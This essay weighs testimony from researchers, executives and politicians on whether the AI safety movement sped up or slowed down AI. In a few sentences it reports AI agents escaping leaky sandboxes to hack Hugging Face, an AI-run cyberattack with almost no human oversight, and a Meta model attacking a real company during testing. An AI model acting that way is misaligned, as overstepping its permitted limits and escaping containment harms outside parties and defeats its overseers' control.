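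Ngo conceded more on the question of hindsight. When a commenter mentioned that Yudkowsky, a critic of the AI companies, had liked an early paper on RLHF, Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him a little towards thinking that the work was "a reasonable bet at the time". Others replied that Yudkowsky had praised a later paper, about training models to write summaries, because its researchers had foreseen that their method would break down under heavy use and had measured how badly. So he hadn't necessarily endorsed RLHF as a whole. Still, the harmful effects of this line of research can't have been completely obvious if the movement's leading pessimist could find something to admire in it.

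Hindsight also skews blame toward people who wrote down their reasoning. Ngo concentrates on Christiano partly because Christiano explained his thinking at length in public, which lets a historian look for mistakes in it years later. Ngo thanks him for this and warns that other people shaped events in ways that are harder to trace.

Ngo lists four current strategies that he thinks are likely to repeat old mistakes. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* reproduces the list: convincing the US government to take AGI much more seriously, building automated alignment researchers, trusting Anthropic as the community once trusted OpenAI, and thinking less clearly about politics in order to fit in. Making these predictions helps guard against hindsight, because everyone will be able to see that he was wrong if the strategies turn out well.

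### What Ngo gains and what he risks

Ngo says readers should be "more skeptical of both me personally and also the strategies I'm endorsing", since he is recommending sacrifice after getting money and prestige from OpenAI. One commenter told him that his contrarian posts have won him status and upvotes, and that he probably has more respect now than when he worked at OpenAI. Ngo also thinks that some people in the community were wary of him while he was seeking power, and that this is partly why he now has a kind of mentorship he lacked earlier.

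His departure from OpenAI is weaker evidence of courage than it might seem. He says he deserves little credit for it, since he left mainly because the company dissolved his team, though he could have stayed with much less freedom. He claims more credit for leaving DeepMind in 2020, when he had less money and prestige to fall back on.

Ngo also has a rival research programme to promote. He works on agent foundations, supervises students in it, and says he is writing the series in significant part to convince talented people to do more foundational research. The researchers he criticises most, such as Christiano, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, belong to the more practical tradition that drew people and money away from that kind of work. When Marks asked which of his claims would still hold if a reader rejected his views about how science works, Ngo said he mostly couldn't separate the claims from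 those views.

Marks has an obvious stake, since Ngo would like people in jobs like his to do something else. He nevertheless agrees that he has followed much the same policy as Christiano, and this concession deserves some weight because it would have been easier to deny the resemblance. He says he would abandon the policy if it had made things worse, but he disputes that Ngo has weighed the benefits properly.

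Ngo writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that a company called Resolution recently offered him a job as an agent foundations researcher, then withdrew the offer because its leaders worried that his public political opinions would put off other recruits. He had sent them a politics curriculum whose topics include racial differences in IQ and the feminization of academia, but Irving, one of the leaders, was more concerned about his tweets. The company was not punishing him for criticising the safety movement, so the lost job doesn't show that the criticism was against his interests. Ngo also hints that he is wealthy enough to speak more freely than younger researchers can.

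The episode gives Ngo a possible grievance, because the second retrospective criticises Irving's part in bringing large language models to DeepMind. But some of his criticism predates the grievance, since during the interviews he gave Resolution a document that warned against automating alignment research. He also credits Resolution's leaders with taking deep theories of intelligence seriously, and says it was his own mistake to accept the offer without thinking harder about the risks of joining.

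All this suggests trusting some of Ngo's claims more than others. He is most believable about his own conduct, because few people would falsely claim to have suppressed a warning out of fear of their future employer, and he gains little from the admission beyond a reputation for honesty. His reports of what Schulman and Altman said are also good evidence, though he is recalling conversations from several years ago. His verdict on other people's sincerity deserves much less weight, since he can't see into their minds and stands to gain if readers lose faith in their kind of research.

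### Restraint leaves no record

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo with an example from his own group. Early in 2023, he says, the group discussed why language models were bad at long tasks and what might help, such as letting them write down intermediate steps. These seemed like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and went back to theoretical work. Kulveit writes that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". If the group had been less scrupulous, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Instead it struggled for several years to keep people and get funding, though it has been growing since its funding increased in 2026.

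Kulveit makes the same point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo admires for his integrity. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, left in protest and used the attention to warn the public. Kulveit argues that if Kokotajlo had been more far-sighted, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of him. Kulveit says this is also partly true of Ngo, whose readers pay attention to him because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

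Ngo replies that communities which do reward restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. But it's hard to reward restraint that nobody can verify. A commenter who had offered to donate to Kulveit's group pointed out that anyone can claim not to have done things. Someone else suggested that inventors publish a coded fingerprint of each dangerous idea, then reveal the idea once others had made the same discovery. A third person had considered this and found that proving you had a good version of an idea you've decided not to pursue takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments.

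A history based on what people published will undercount whatever the safety movement held back, which matters for the net-negative claim, because restraint usually leaves no record comparable to the papers, products and investments that acceleration produces. Ngo mentions that MIRI kept its research private by default because it feared that publishing would advance AI capabilities. He also mentions a researcher known as Janus, who learned that models do better when they write out their reasoning and, as Ngo understands it, avoided publicizing this for over a year before the method became widespread. Such secrecy may not have achieved much. The former OpenAI colleague who criticised WebGPT had also pressed EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, to keep quiet about the same method, and now doubts that it made any difference.

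It isn't clear how much status people lose by criticising the AI companies or staying away from them. One commenter says that the community respects early AI company staff, such as Richard Ngo, much more than people like Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations researcher at MIRI. As a test, he searched YouTube and found a huge number of talks and podcasts by Ngo but only a couple of presentations by Garrabrant. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, disagreed. Among the people immediately around him, he wrote, working or having worked at an AI company "is a pretty big hit to your reputation", and he is much more likely to invite Garrabrant to a private event than to invite a former company employee. Garrabrant's low profile may also be partly his own choice, or a result of how technical his work is.

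Habryka's remark is about social standing and should not be counted as support for the net-negative claim. It mainly helps in judging what other speakers risk. Someone in Habryka's circle who condemns the companies may well gain friends by doing so. Ngo has moved from a setting where such criticism was risky to one where many people welcome it.

### Yudkowsky, Hoffman and Ellen

Yudkowsky condemned OpenAI long before Ngo did. He has said that nothing else Elon Musk does could make up for the damage that launching OpenAI did to humanity's chances of survival. In his view, people concerned about advanced AI had begun to cooperate, and Musk turned this into a contest over who would own the technology. Yudkowsky was one of the few people working on the subject at the time, so he could see whether people were cooperating, but he could only guess whether they would have continued without OpenAI.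 Google already owned DeepMind and had strong commercial reasons to press ahead.

Yudkowsky's accusation against Musk counts against the movement only if Musk was part of it. Musk wasn't a safety researcher, but he feared AI, gave money to the cause and helped to start OpenAI partly for that reason. It is also fairly comfortable for Yudkowsky to blame Musk rather than himself. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to found OpenAI, and Ngo lists him among several influential people who have never published a proper retrospective on their own role. If Yudkowsky admitted that his warnings had helped to start the race, that would be much stronger evidence than his criticism of Musk.

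Ben Hoffman, a writer close to the same community, argued in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, that OpenAI made humanity less safe. He was judging the company from outside, by its declared aim of advancing AI and sharing the results widely. Ngo cites the comments on one of Hoffman's posts as an example of how strongly the community resisted criticism of AI companies. Ngo also concedes that Hoffman's case supports Kulveit's point, because Hoffman saw the problem early and the wider community has hardly noticed him. Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy funder of AI safety, later gave money to some of Hoffman's collaborators, but not to Hoffman. Hoffman's criticism seems to have brought him little reward, which is a reason to believe he meant it, but not evidence of how much harm OpenAI did.

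Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, argues that eight people who worked together at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic acted like moderate accelerationists from the beginning. He says they scaled up language models in the name of safety, then started a competitor that pushed other AI companies to go faster. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

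Ellen says he wrote the piece to get people talking more about how safety researchers had sped up AI. He calls it unbalanced and admits that leaving out the good things Anthropic's staff have done feels unfair. He also believes that nobody can control AGI well enough to make it safe. Anyone who believes this will give little credit to research on controlling it, so his verdict follows almost automatically once he has shown some acceleration. A reader who thinks the research might work can accept all his dates and job titles and still reach the opposite conclusion.

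Ellen doesn't claim to have seen these events himself. For Amodei's years at OpenAI he relies heavily on *Empire of AI* by the journalist Karen Hao. Ngo draws on the same book, along with Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, so his agreement with Ellen about Amodei is not fully independent evidence. The two share much of their outlook but disagree about Hao's most important claim, that only OpenAI could have set off the race to build giant language models. Ellen's estimate of several years relies on that claim. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says Hao is wrong because she underrates how steadily computing gets cheaper.

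### Resigning from a company is a different accusation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of racing. Shortly before, Ngo had complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier. Giving up his job is good evidence that Coxon sincerely believes the race is dangerous. But his accusation is about what companies are doing now, so it isn't testimony that the safety movement has done more harm than good. Someone could leave Anthropic in protest and still believe that the movement's research, warnings and campaigns had made the world safer.

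## Statements by the heads of competing AI companies

On 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". A newsletter article, Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), reproduces the whole post. Altman marked this verdict as his opinion, then gave three facts in support of it:

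- Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, including Altman.
- He helped DeepMind get funded when few respectable people would discuss AGI.
- He was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman can speak with most authority about OpenAI, because he helped decide to start it and knows what he had read and what the founders said to each other. But "critical" implies that they might not have gone ahead without Yudkowsky, and even a founder can only make a well-informed guess about that. Altman is also a good witness to his own interest in AGI. In 2015 he was already blogging about how close machines might be to surpassing human intelligence, though this doesn't show where he got the idea. He didn't work at DeepMind, and records are a better guide to who funded it.

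In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he and Altman had never met, as far as he could remember. If so, any influence he had on Altman came through his writing or other people, and he cannot confirm or deny what motivated OpenAI's founders.

Altman was praising Yudkowsky for the acceleration, not admitting harm, and he had something to gain from the post. By crediting Yudkowsky with OpenAI's existence, he implied that warnings about AI only bring AGI closer, and he presented one of his harshest critics as a forerunner of the company. He gave up little by sharing the credit, since Yudkowsky had no competing company.

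Altman's post is fair evidence that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI's founders, but very poor evidence of how much he sped up AI. Altman's co-founders could contradict him if he falsely wrote that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI's founding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had a 2% chance of writing this if it was true and a 0.4% chance if it was false. He would then be five times as likely to write it if it was true. Nobody could refute the claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AI, and Altman might well have exaggerated to tease a critic. If the chances for that claim are 2% and 1.6%, he would be only 1.25 times as likely to write it if it was true.

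### What rivals accuse each other of

Heads of AI companies rarely accuse safety work of speeding up AI. They more often describe safety warnings as a sales technique or a way to get rules that hurt competitors. The accusation that safety work sped up AI would persuade only people who think faster progress is bad, and those people would also object to the accuser's own products. The executives' silence is therefore almost no evidence that safety work didn't speed up AI.

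Two of the most persistent critics are Yann LeCun and Jensen Huang, neither of whom runs a direct competitor of OpenAI or Anthropic. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, AMI Labs. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips most of the industry depends on.

| Speaker and date | Target | Main charge | Commercial interest |
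|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2023 | Yudkowsky | Sped AI up (meant as credit) | Building AGI |
| LeCun, October 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Seeking rules that hurt competitors | Worked for Meta, which relied on open models |
| Huang, June 2025 | Amodei | Wants Anthropic to be the only builder | Sells chips to many builders |
| Huang, January 2026 | Unnamed industry leaders | Scaring off investment; seeking rules that help themselves | Sells what the investment buys |
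| Altman, April 2026 | Anthropic | Marketing through fear | Competes for the same customers |
| Huang, September 2026 | People predicting catastrophe | Hidden motives; escaping existing laws | Would lose sales in a slowdown |
| Zuckerberg, September 2026 | Nobody by name | An industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary | Wants Meta to set its own pace |
| LeCun, October 2026 | Amodei, Altman and effective altruists | Frightening the public; bad decisions inside AI companies | Runs a new AI company |

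None of these speakers fully claims that the safety movement has been net-negative, because none weighs the harm against any good the movement has done. Huang came closest in January 2026, as did LeCun in October 2026.

### Fear as a sales technique

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its model Claude Mythos to the public because the model was too good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access to only 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Altman responded on the podcast *Core Memory*. He compared Anthropic to someone who announces they have built a bomb and then offers chosen customers a shelter for $100 million, according to *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, a Romanian-language HotNews.ro report based on Business Insider. Altman added that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that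 fear was probably the most effective way to justify this.

OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, made much the same charge in a leaked memo. Mint's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun rejects Anthropic’s 50 percent job loss prediction* quotes Dresser as writing that Anthropic's story rests on "fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". Dresser works for Altman and is responsible for winning customers, so the memo adds very little independent support.

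Altman would probably have called the Mythos announcement marketing whether or not Anthropic's fears were sincere, and a warning can be both profitable and true. Outsiders can test how dangerous Mythos is without judging anyone's motives. Altman granted that some safety concerns are legitimate and that some very dangerous models will need a different kind of release. This concession helps Anthropic's case, so it deserves more weight than the comparison with a bomb.

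In the same interview, Altman suggested that Anthropic was partly to blame for a recent attack on his home, saying that neither talk of doom nor the way Anthropic speaks about OpenAI had helped. Altman has no special insight into the attacker's motives, which an investigation might establish.

LeCun disagrees with Altman about whether fear works as marketing. He calls the warnings from Amodei and Altman "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If LeCun is right, the warnings hurt their companies, which makes them more like statements against interest and therefore more believable. LeCun avoids this conclusion by saying that Amodei is "completely deluded". In April 2026 he had also allowed for a selfish motive, writing that people like Amodei, who had predicted mass job losses, were either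 deluded or biased by an interest in magnifying the impact of their own work (Financial Express, *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei 'deluded'*).

Amodei rejected the "doom marketing" charge in June 2026, as The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports. He would deny it whether or not it were true, so his denial should hardly change anyone's mind.

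### Shutting out competitors

Well before Mythos, LeCun was accusing safety-minded companies of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying", and said that if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he also thought talk of extinction distracted people from present harms such as data theft and the exploitation of workers. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* notes that LeCun's employer, Meta, relied on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Rules against such models would have hurt the company.

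LeCun repeated the charge after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he said that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to get rules that would put open models at a disadvantage. He has continued to say similar things since leaving Meta, so his salary there can't fully explain them. He still has a stake, because he backs Tapestry, a project to train a shared model that countries could adapt as their own (Belshaw 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). But people also choose projects that fit what they already believe, so his support for open models may have led to his interests as much as it resulted from them.

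Altman was one of LeCun's targets in 2023, and by 2026 he was making nearly the same accusation against Anthropic. But in an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, Altman himself wrote that a release would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. The email became public in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes it on his weblog. Because Altman was writing to colleagues rather than the public, the email is better evidence of how he reasoned about competition than anything he says on a podcast, but it doesn't show that Anthropic reasoned differently.

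Huang's criticism is more personal. *Jensen Huang has a bone to pick with Dario Amodei* (Nusca, 2025) reports that, at the Viva Technology conference in Paris in June 2025, he said Amodei believes "that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Huang added that Amodei thinks AI is too expensive for anyone else to build, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Anthropic replied that Huang was putting words in Amodei's mouth, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*. By August, Amodei was calling out an "outrageous lie", according to the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Huang's account can be checked against the prediction he was answering, in which Amodei said AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. That is far less than everyone losing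 their jobs, and it implies nothing about who should build AI.

Huang has since changed his account of what the companies want. In January 2026 he suggested that those asking governments for heavier regulation were serving themselves. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that in September he said they were "actually not asking for more laws" and wanted relief from existing ones. A company could want some new rules and protection from old ones. But Huang remained suspicious after reversing the claim he had based his suspicion on, which suggests that he would voice it whatever the companies asked for. He also said that he didn't know what their motives were.

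A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales. The company has also spent more than a year lobbying in Washington to sell more chips to China, while Amodei has compared AI to enriched uranium, according to The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* (2026). When CBS News asked why Americans should trust him on safety given these incentives, Huang answered that Nvidia's success depends on the safe use of its products. That may be true, but any supplier would say it. Huang takes some risk by insulting people whose companies need his chips, though they have few other suppliers.

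### Harm from frightening people

Huang made his broadest charge on the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem* reports him saying that predictions of catastrophe do damage because they scare investors and policymakers away from the work that would make AI safer and more useful. The safety movement would then be undermining its own goal. This is nearly the opposite of the effect Altman's post describes, since scaring investors away would not speed up AI development.

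Nvidia's success suggests that fear has not greatly reduced investment in AI. The National found no sign in April 2026 that the company's profits were slowing, and CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* reported in September that demand for its chips had raised its market value to $5.3 trillion. Particular safety projects may still have lost funding, but the report of Huang's interview gives no example. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by suggesting the opposite, that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the intense rivalry between those two companies. This is the journalists' judgement and needs its own evidence, but it fits the investment figures better than Huang's theory does.

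LeCun told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone is "incredibly destructive". He also said that effective altruists inside AI companies suffer from a paranoia that leads them to make poor decisions. Forlini notes that the *Financial Times* had reported that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute were seeking counselling or taking time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. That supports LeCun's point about distress, but it doesn't show that anyone made a poor decision as a result, and Forlini's account of the interview gives no example of one.

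LeCun is more specific about the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He says they did exactly what people had asked them to do, and got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". An OpenAI safety researcher has also said that AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. This criticism is harder to dismiss than LeCun's because it applies to the researcher's own employer. If both are right, the incident gives less reason to fear that AI systems have dangerous aims of their own, but it doesn't settle whether that fear has done any harm.

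### Too little safety, or no need for a pact

Elon Musk, who now competes with OpenAI through SpaceXAI, complains that OpenAI abandoned the open, non-profit character he had intended for it. He knows those intentions first-hand because he was a founder, but he also benefits as a competitor if people think the company betrayed them. Anthropic's criticism is mostly implicit, in that Amodei left OpenAI to start a company that he presents as putting much more emphasis on safety. Both complaints amount to saying that OpenAI did too little for safety, so they count against the safety movement only if one treats OpenAI as part of it.

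In September 2026 Altman and Musk backed a proposal by Amodei to coordinate a slowdown. Altman's support is somewhat at odds with his accusation of fear-based marketing five months earlier, but he risked little by endorsing a pact that nobody had yet agreed to or could enforce.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a post on 15 September that every AI company has the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe pace on its own. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety, and added, "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would." He named no other company, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), but the post came days after Amodei's proposal.

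Zuckerberg is in a position to know why Meta delayed Muse, and Meta's staff could contradict him if he had made the reason up. The delay doesn't show that Meta's incentives were strong enough. The Italian news site Punto Informatico reports in *Mark Zuckerberg* that Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during an outside test in early August. Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down* reports that he also argued that month that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. He might reply that one company's delay doesn't hold back the others. Still, he treats a one-month delay imposed by a government as a national risk while treating Meta's own delay of several months as ordinary good practice, a view that also suits Meta.

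Zuckerberg called trust and alignment the most important capabilities that will set AI models apart, and said any company neglecting them would fall behind. If he is right, progress in alignment also gives companies better products to sell. Ngo thinks this is how safety researchers sped up AI.

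## The case made by accelerationists and their political allies

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accuses the safety movement of causing deaths by holding AI back. He published the first of two essays making this case, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), in June because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023) in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) followed in October and makes the argument more bluntly.

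### Deaths from delay

The argument is that AI can prevent a great many deaths and that warnings about AI delay it, so the people giving the warnings share the blame for deaths that AI would have prevented. In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls such deaths "a form of murder". His examples of what AI could prevent include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also lists "existential risk" among the names for a campaign against technology that he says has lasted six decades.

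AI will plausibly save many lives, though Andreessen doesn't estimate how many or how soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI will eventually prevent 5 million deaths a year, and that the safety movement delays the whole process by six months. Few people would die from the delay at first, because the benefits would build up slowly. But every later improvement would also come six months late, and over time the loss would add up to half a year of the full benefit, or 2.5 million deaths.

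The conclusion also requires that the delay saves hardly anyone. In a world of 8 billion people, a six-month delay that cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 1 in 3,200 would be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused. Andreessen avoids this problem by denying that there is any such chance. He says that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a program doesn't have to be alive to do something its makers didn't intend, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in came nowhere near threatening humanity, but it means that "AI isn't alive" can't settle the question. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's June essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he still thinks Andreessen never seriously addresses the possibility.

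Andreessen has a better point when he asks what would falsify a prediction of extinction, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. His own claim is similarly hard to test, because nobody can count the people a technology would have saved had it been developed.

Neither essay names an AI product that the safety movement had delayed. The manifesto's main precedent is nuclear power, which Andreessen thinks excessive caution held back for decades. Yet in the June essay he contrasts AI with plutonium, because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open-source software. He says AI will be everywhere, "like air", and calls banning it futile. If that is right, the movement can't have caused many deaths by delaying AI. He also says health care is among the sectors most resistant to new technology, and blames government intervention. Much of that intervention is older than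 the AI safety movement, so delays to AI-designed drugs may be unrelated to fear of AI.

The economist Tyler Cowen opposed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. In Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?*, he wrote in May 2024 that it "got nowhere", and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had released better services that spring. He was more worried about hundreds of pending state bills, including a Californian one that would have required advance approval for advanced systems. Cowen thought the movement had peaked, which now looks wrong. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had called for more regulation by September 2026.

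The Trump administration provided a clearer case of a government taking AI away from its users. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos may have encouraged the order, but the administration rejects most such warnings.

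### Slower or faster

Andreessen and the insiders both conclude that the movement has done harm, but for opposite reasons. He thinks it slowed AI down and that the delay is harmful, while they think it sped AI up and that getting AI earlier is worse.

| | Earlier AI is worse | Earlier AI is better |
|---|---|---|
| The movement sped AI up | Harm, as some insiders fear | Benefit, as Altman implied |
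| The movement slowed AI down | Benefit, as campaigners for a pause hope | Harm, as Andreessen says |

The two charges therefore don't strengthen each other. If the insiders are right that the movement sped AI up, and Andreessen is right that faster AI saves lives, then the movement has saved lives.

Both charges could hold if the movement sped up one part of AI and slowed another. Safety-minded founders and funders might have started the race to build large models earlier, while later campaigns for regulation held back useful products such as medical software. Someone who thinks the models are dangerous and the software is useful could then blame the movement for both, but only if the delay was longer than the head start or the software never needed the newest models. If regulation held up software that depends on the models for one year, but the models came two years early, patients would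 still get the software a year sooner than without the movement. Andreessen can't make this combined charge, because he wants large companies to build AI as fast as they can.

The known delays are short. In 2026 Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Remmelt Ellen, by contrast, guesses that OpenAI brought products like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. His guess may be far too high, but even a tenth of it would be longer than Anthropic's pause.

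When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, accelerationists believed they had caught the AI safety movement trying to stop AI. Andreessen posted "E/acc!", short for effective accelerationism, a play on effective altruism. Effective accelerationists want to push innovation and capitalism as far as they will go, even if society becomes less stable. An account called "Beff Jezos" wrote that the doomers' plan had always been to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reported that weekend that the exact reason for the firing wasn't public, though several reports pointed to worries about safety. Altman was soon back in charge, so even if the accelerationists were right about the motive, the attempt to slow AI failed.

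### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen also argues that people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe lend respectability to rules that would give large AI companies a cartel. In the June essay, he compares these people to the devout Baptists who supported Prohibition because they believed drink was destroying society. He compares the heads of large AI companies who want rules that protect them from start-ups and open-source software to the bootleggers who profited from the ban by selling illegal liquor. Fortune (2023) reports that he repeated the comparison that summer on a podcast sponsored by his firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

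In Andreessen's account, the Baptists can do harm even if they are honest and right about the danger. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and he says those banks are now much larger. This is a reasonable warning about good intentions, but the banks might have grown as much or more without the law.

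Andreessen then blurs his own distinction by saying that people who receive a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" are probably bootleggers too. Jacobs followed the link behind one of his examples and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. Andreessen also applies the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer to people who warn about AI while building or funding it: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." That might be true of some of them, but Andreessen is guessing at their motives.

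Someone who fears a catastrophe could accept the whole cartel argument and still see some good in a cartel. In the model from the Becker Friedman Institute's website, the risk is lower when fewer firms share the same resources. A cartel could still charge too much or hold too much power. But Andreessen's two arguments count against the movement most clearly for people who already share his view that AI is safe.

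### The reaction to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

David Sacks, another venture capitalist, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for more than a year. He was Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, recounts a May 2025 podcast in which Sacks said that losing control of AI and widespread job losses were legitimate worries, but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was attacking a proposal to test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

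On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for independent evaluators with deep access inside the leading AI companies, shared safety standards and international cooperation on the most dangerous capabilities. Sacks answered the next day in a post quoted in ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* and Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their companies already had a "duopoly on frontier intelligence". But he told them to stop asking for exemptions from antitrust law or for an approval process that would override product liability. If they didn't slow down on their own, he wrote, everyone would know this was another bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

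Sacks's position differs from Andreessen's because he says he would support AI companies that chose to slow down. If slowing AI causes deaths, a voluntary slowdown causes just as many, so Sacks can't be relying on the argument about deaths. His description of a duopoly also weakens the argument about a cartel, because the duopoly formed without the approval process he opposes. Townhall quotes him on the duopoly and then calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America.

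His test of the companies' sincerity isn't very informative either. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would ask for rules that apply to everyone, but so would one that sincerely feared losing its lead to somebody less careful. Sacks suggests that Amodei and Altman simply agree not to build superintelligence. Antitrust law exists to prevent agreements like this, in which competitors hold back a product, so they have an honest reason to ask for an exemption. Still, they could have done more to show they meant it. TechRadar noted at the time that no company supporting the proposal had named a model it would delay.

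Sacks would instead let product liability discipline AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has already chosen this approach and its strict rules start on 9 December. As Sacks says, liability gives a company good reason to prevent a damaging cyberattack. It works less well for a catastrophe so large that the company could never pay for the damage, or that left nobody to bring a lawsuit, and those are the cases that most worry the safety movement.

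Sacks told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a company building advanced AI while believing that such AI would end humanity, and that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Some insiders raise much the same question. The usual answer is that a less careful company would take Anthropic's place, the kind of counterfactual that Ngo distrusts. Sacks makes a similar argument about China, which he says would "race ahead" if America paused all development.

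Trump relies even more heavily on the argument about competition with China. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen", and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He denied downplaying the risks and accepted that some guardrails were possible. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and boasted that his administration had already stopped people like Amodei from doing bad things. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails", as long as America kept its lead over China.

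Vice President JD Vance said the companies' request for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Later that week he compared Amodei and Altman to Victor Frankenstein and said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) argues that this was no different in substance from Trump's position, but Vance's criticism differs in that it blames the people giving the warnings for building what they warn about. Ngo makes a similar criticism of alignment researchers, though Vance was talking about the heads of companies.

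Dossier, a website hostile to the safety movement, offers a cruder version of the cartel charge. It says Amodei and his collaborators want to exclude smaller competitors with "impossibly high compliance costs", but it doesn't estimate those costs. It also claims the campaign has backfired by uniting powerful opponents. If so, the movement has made safety rules less likely, which only people who want those rules would consider a harm.

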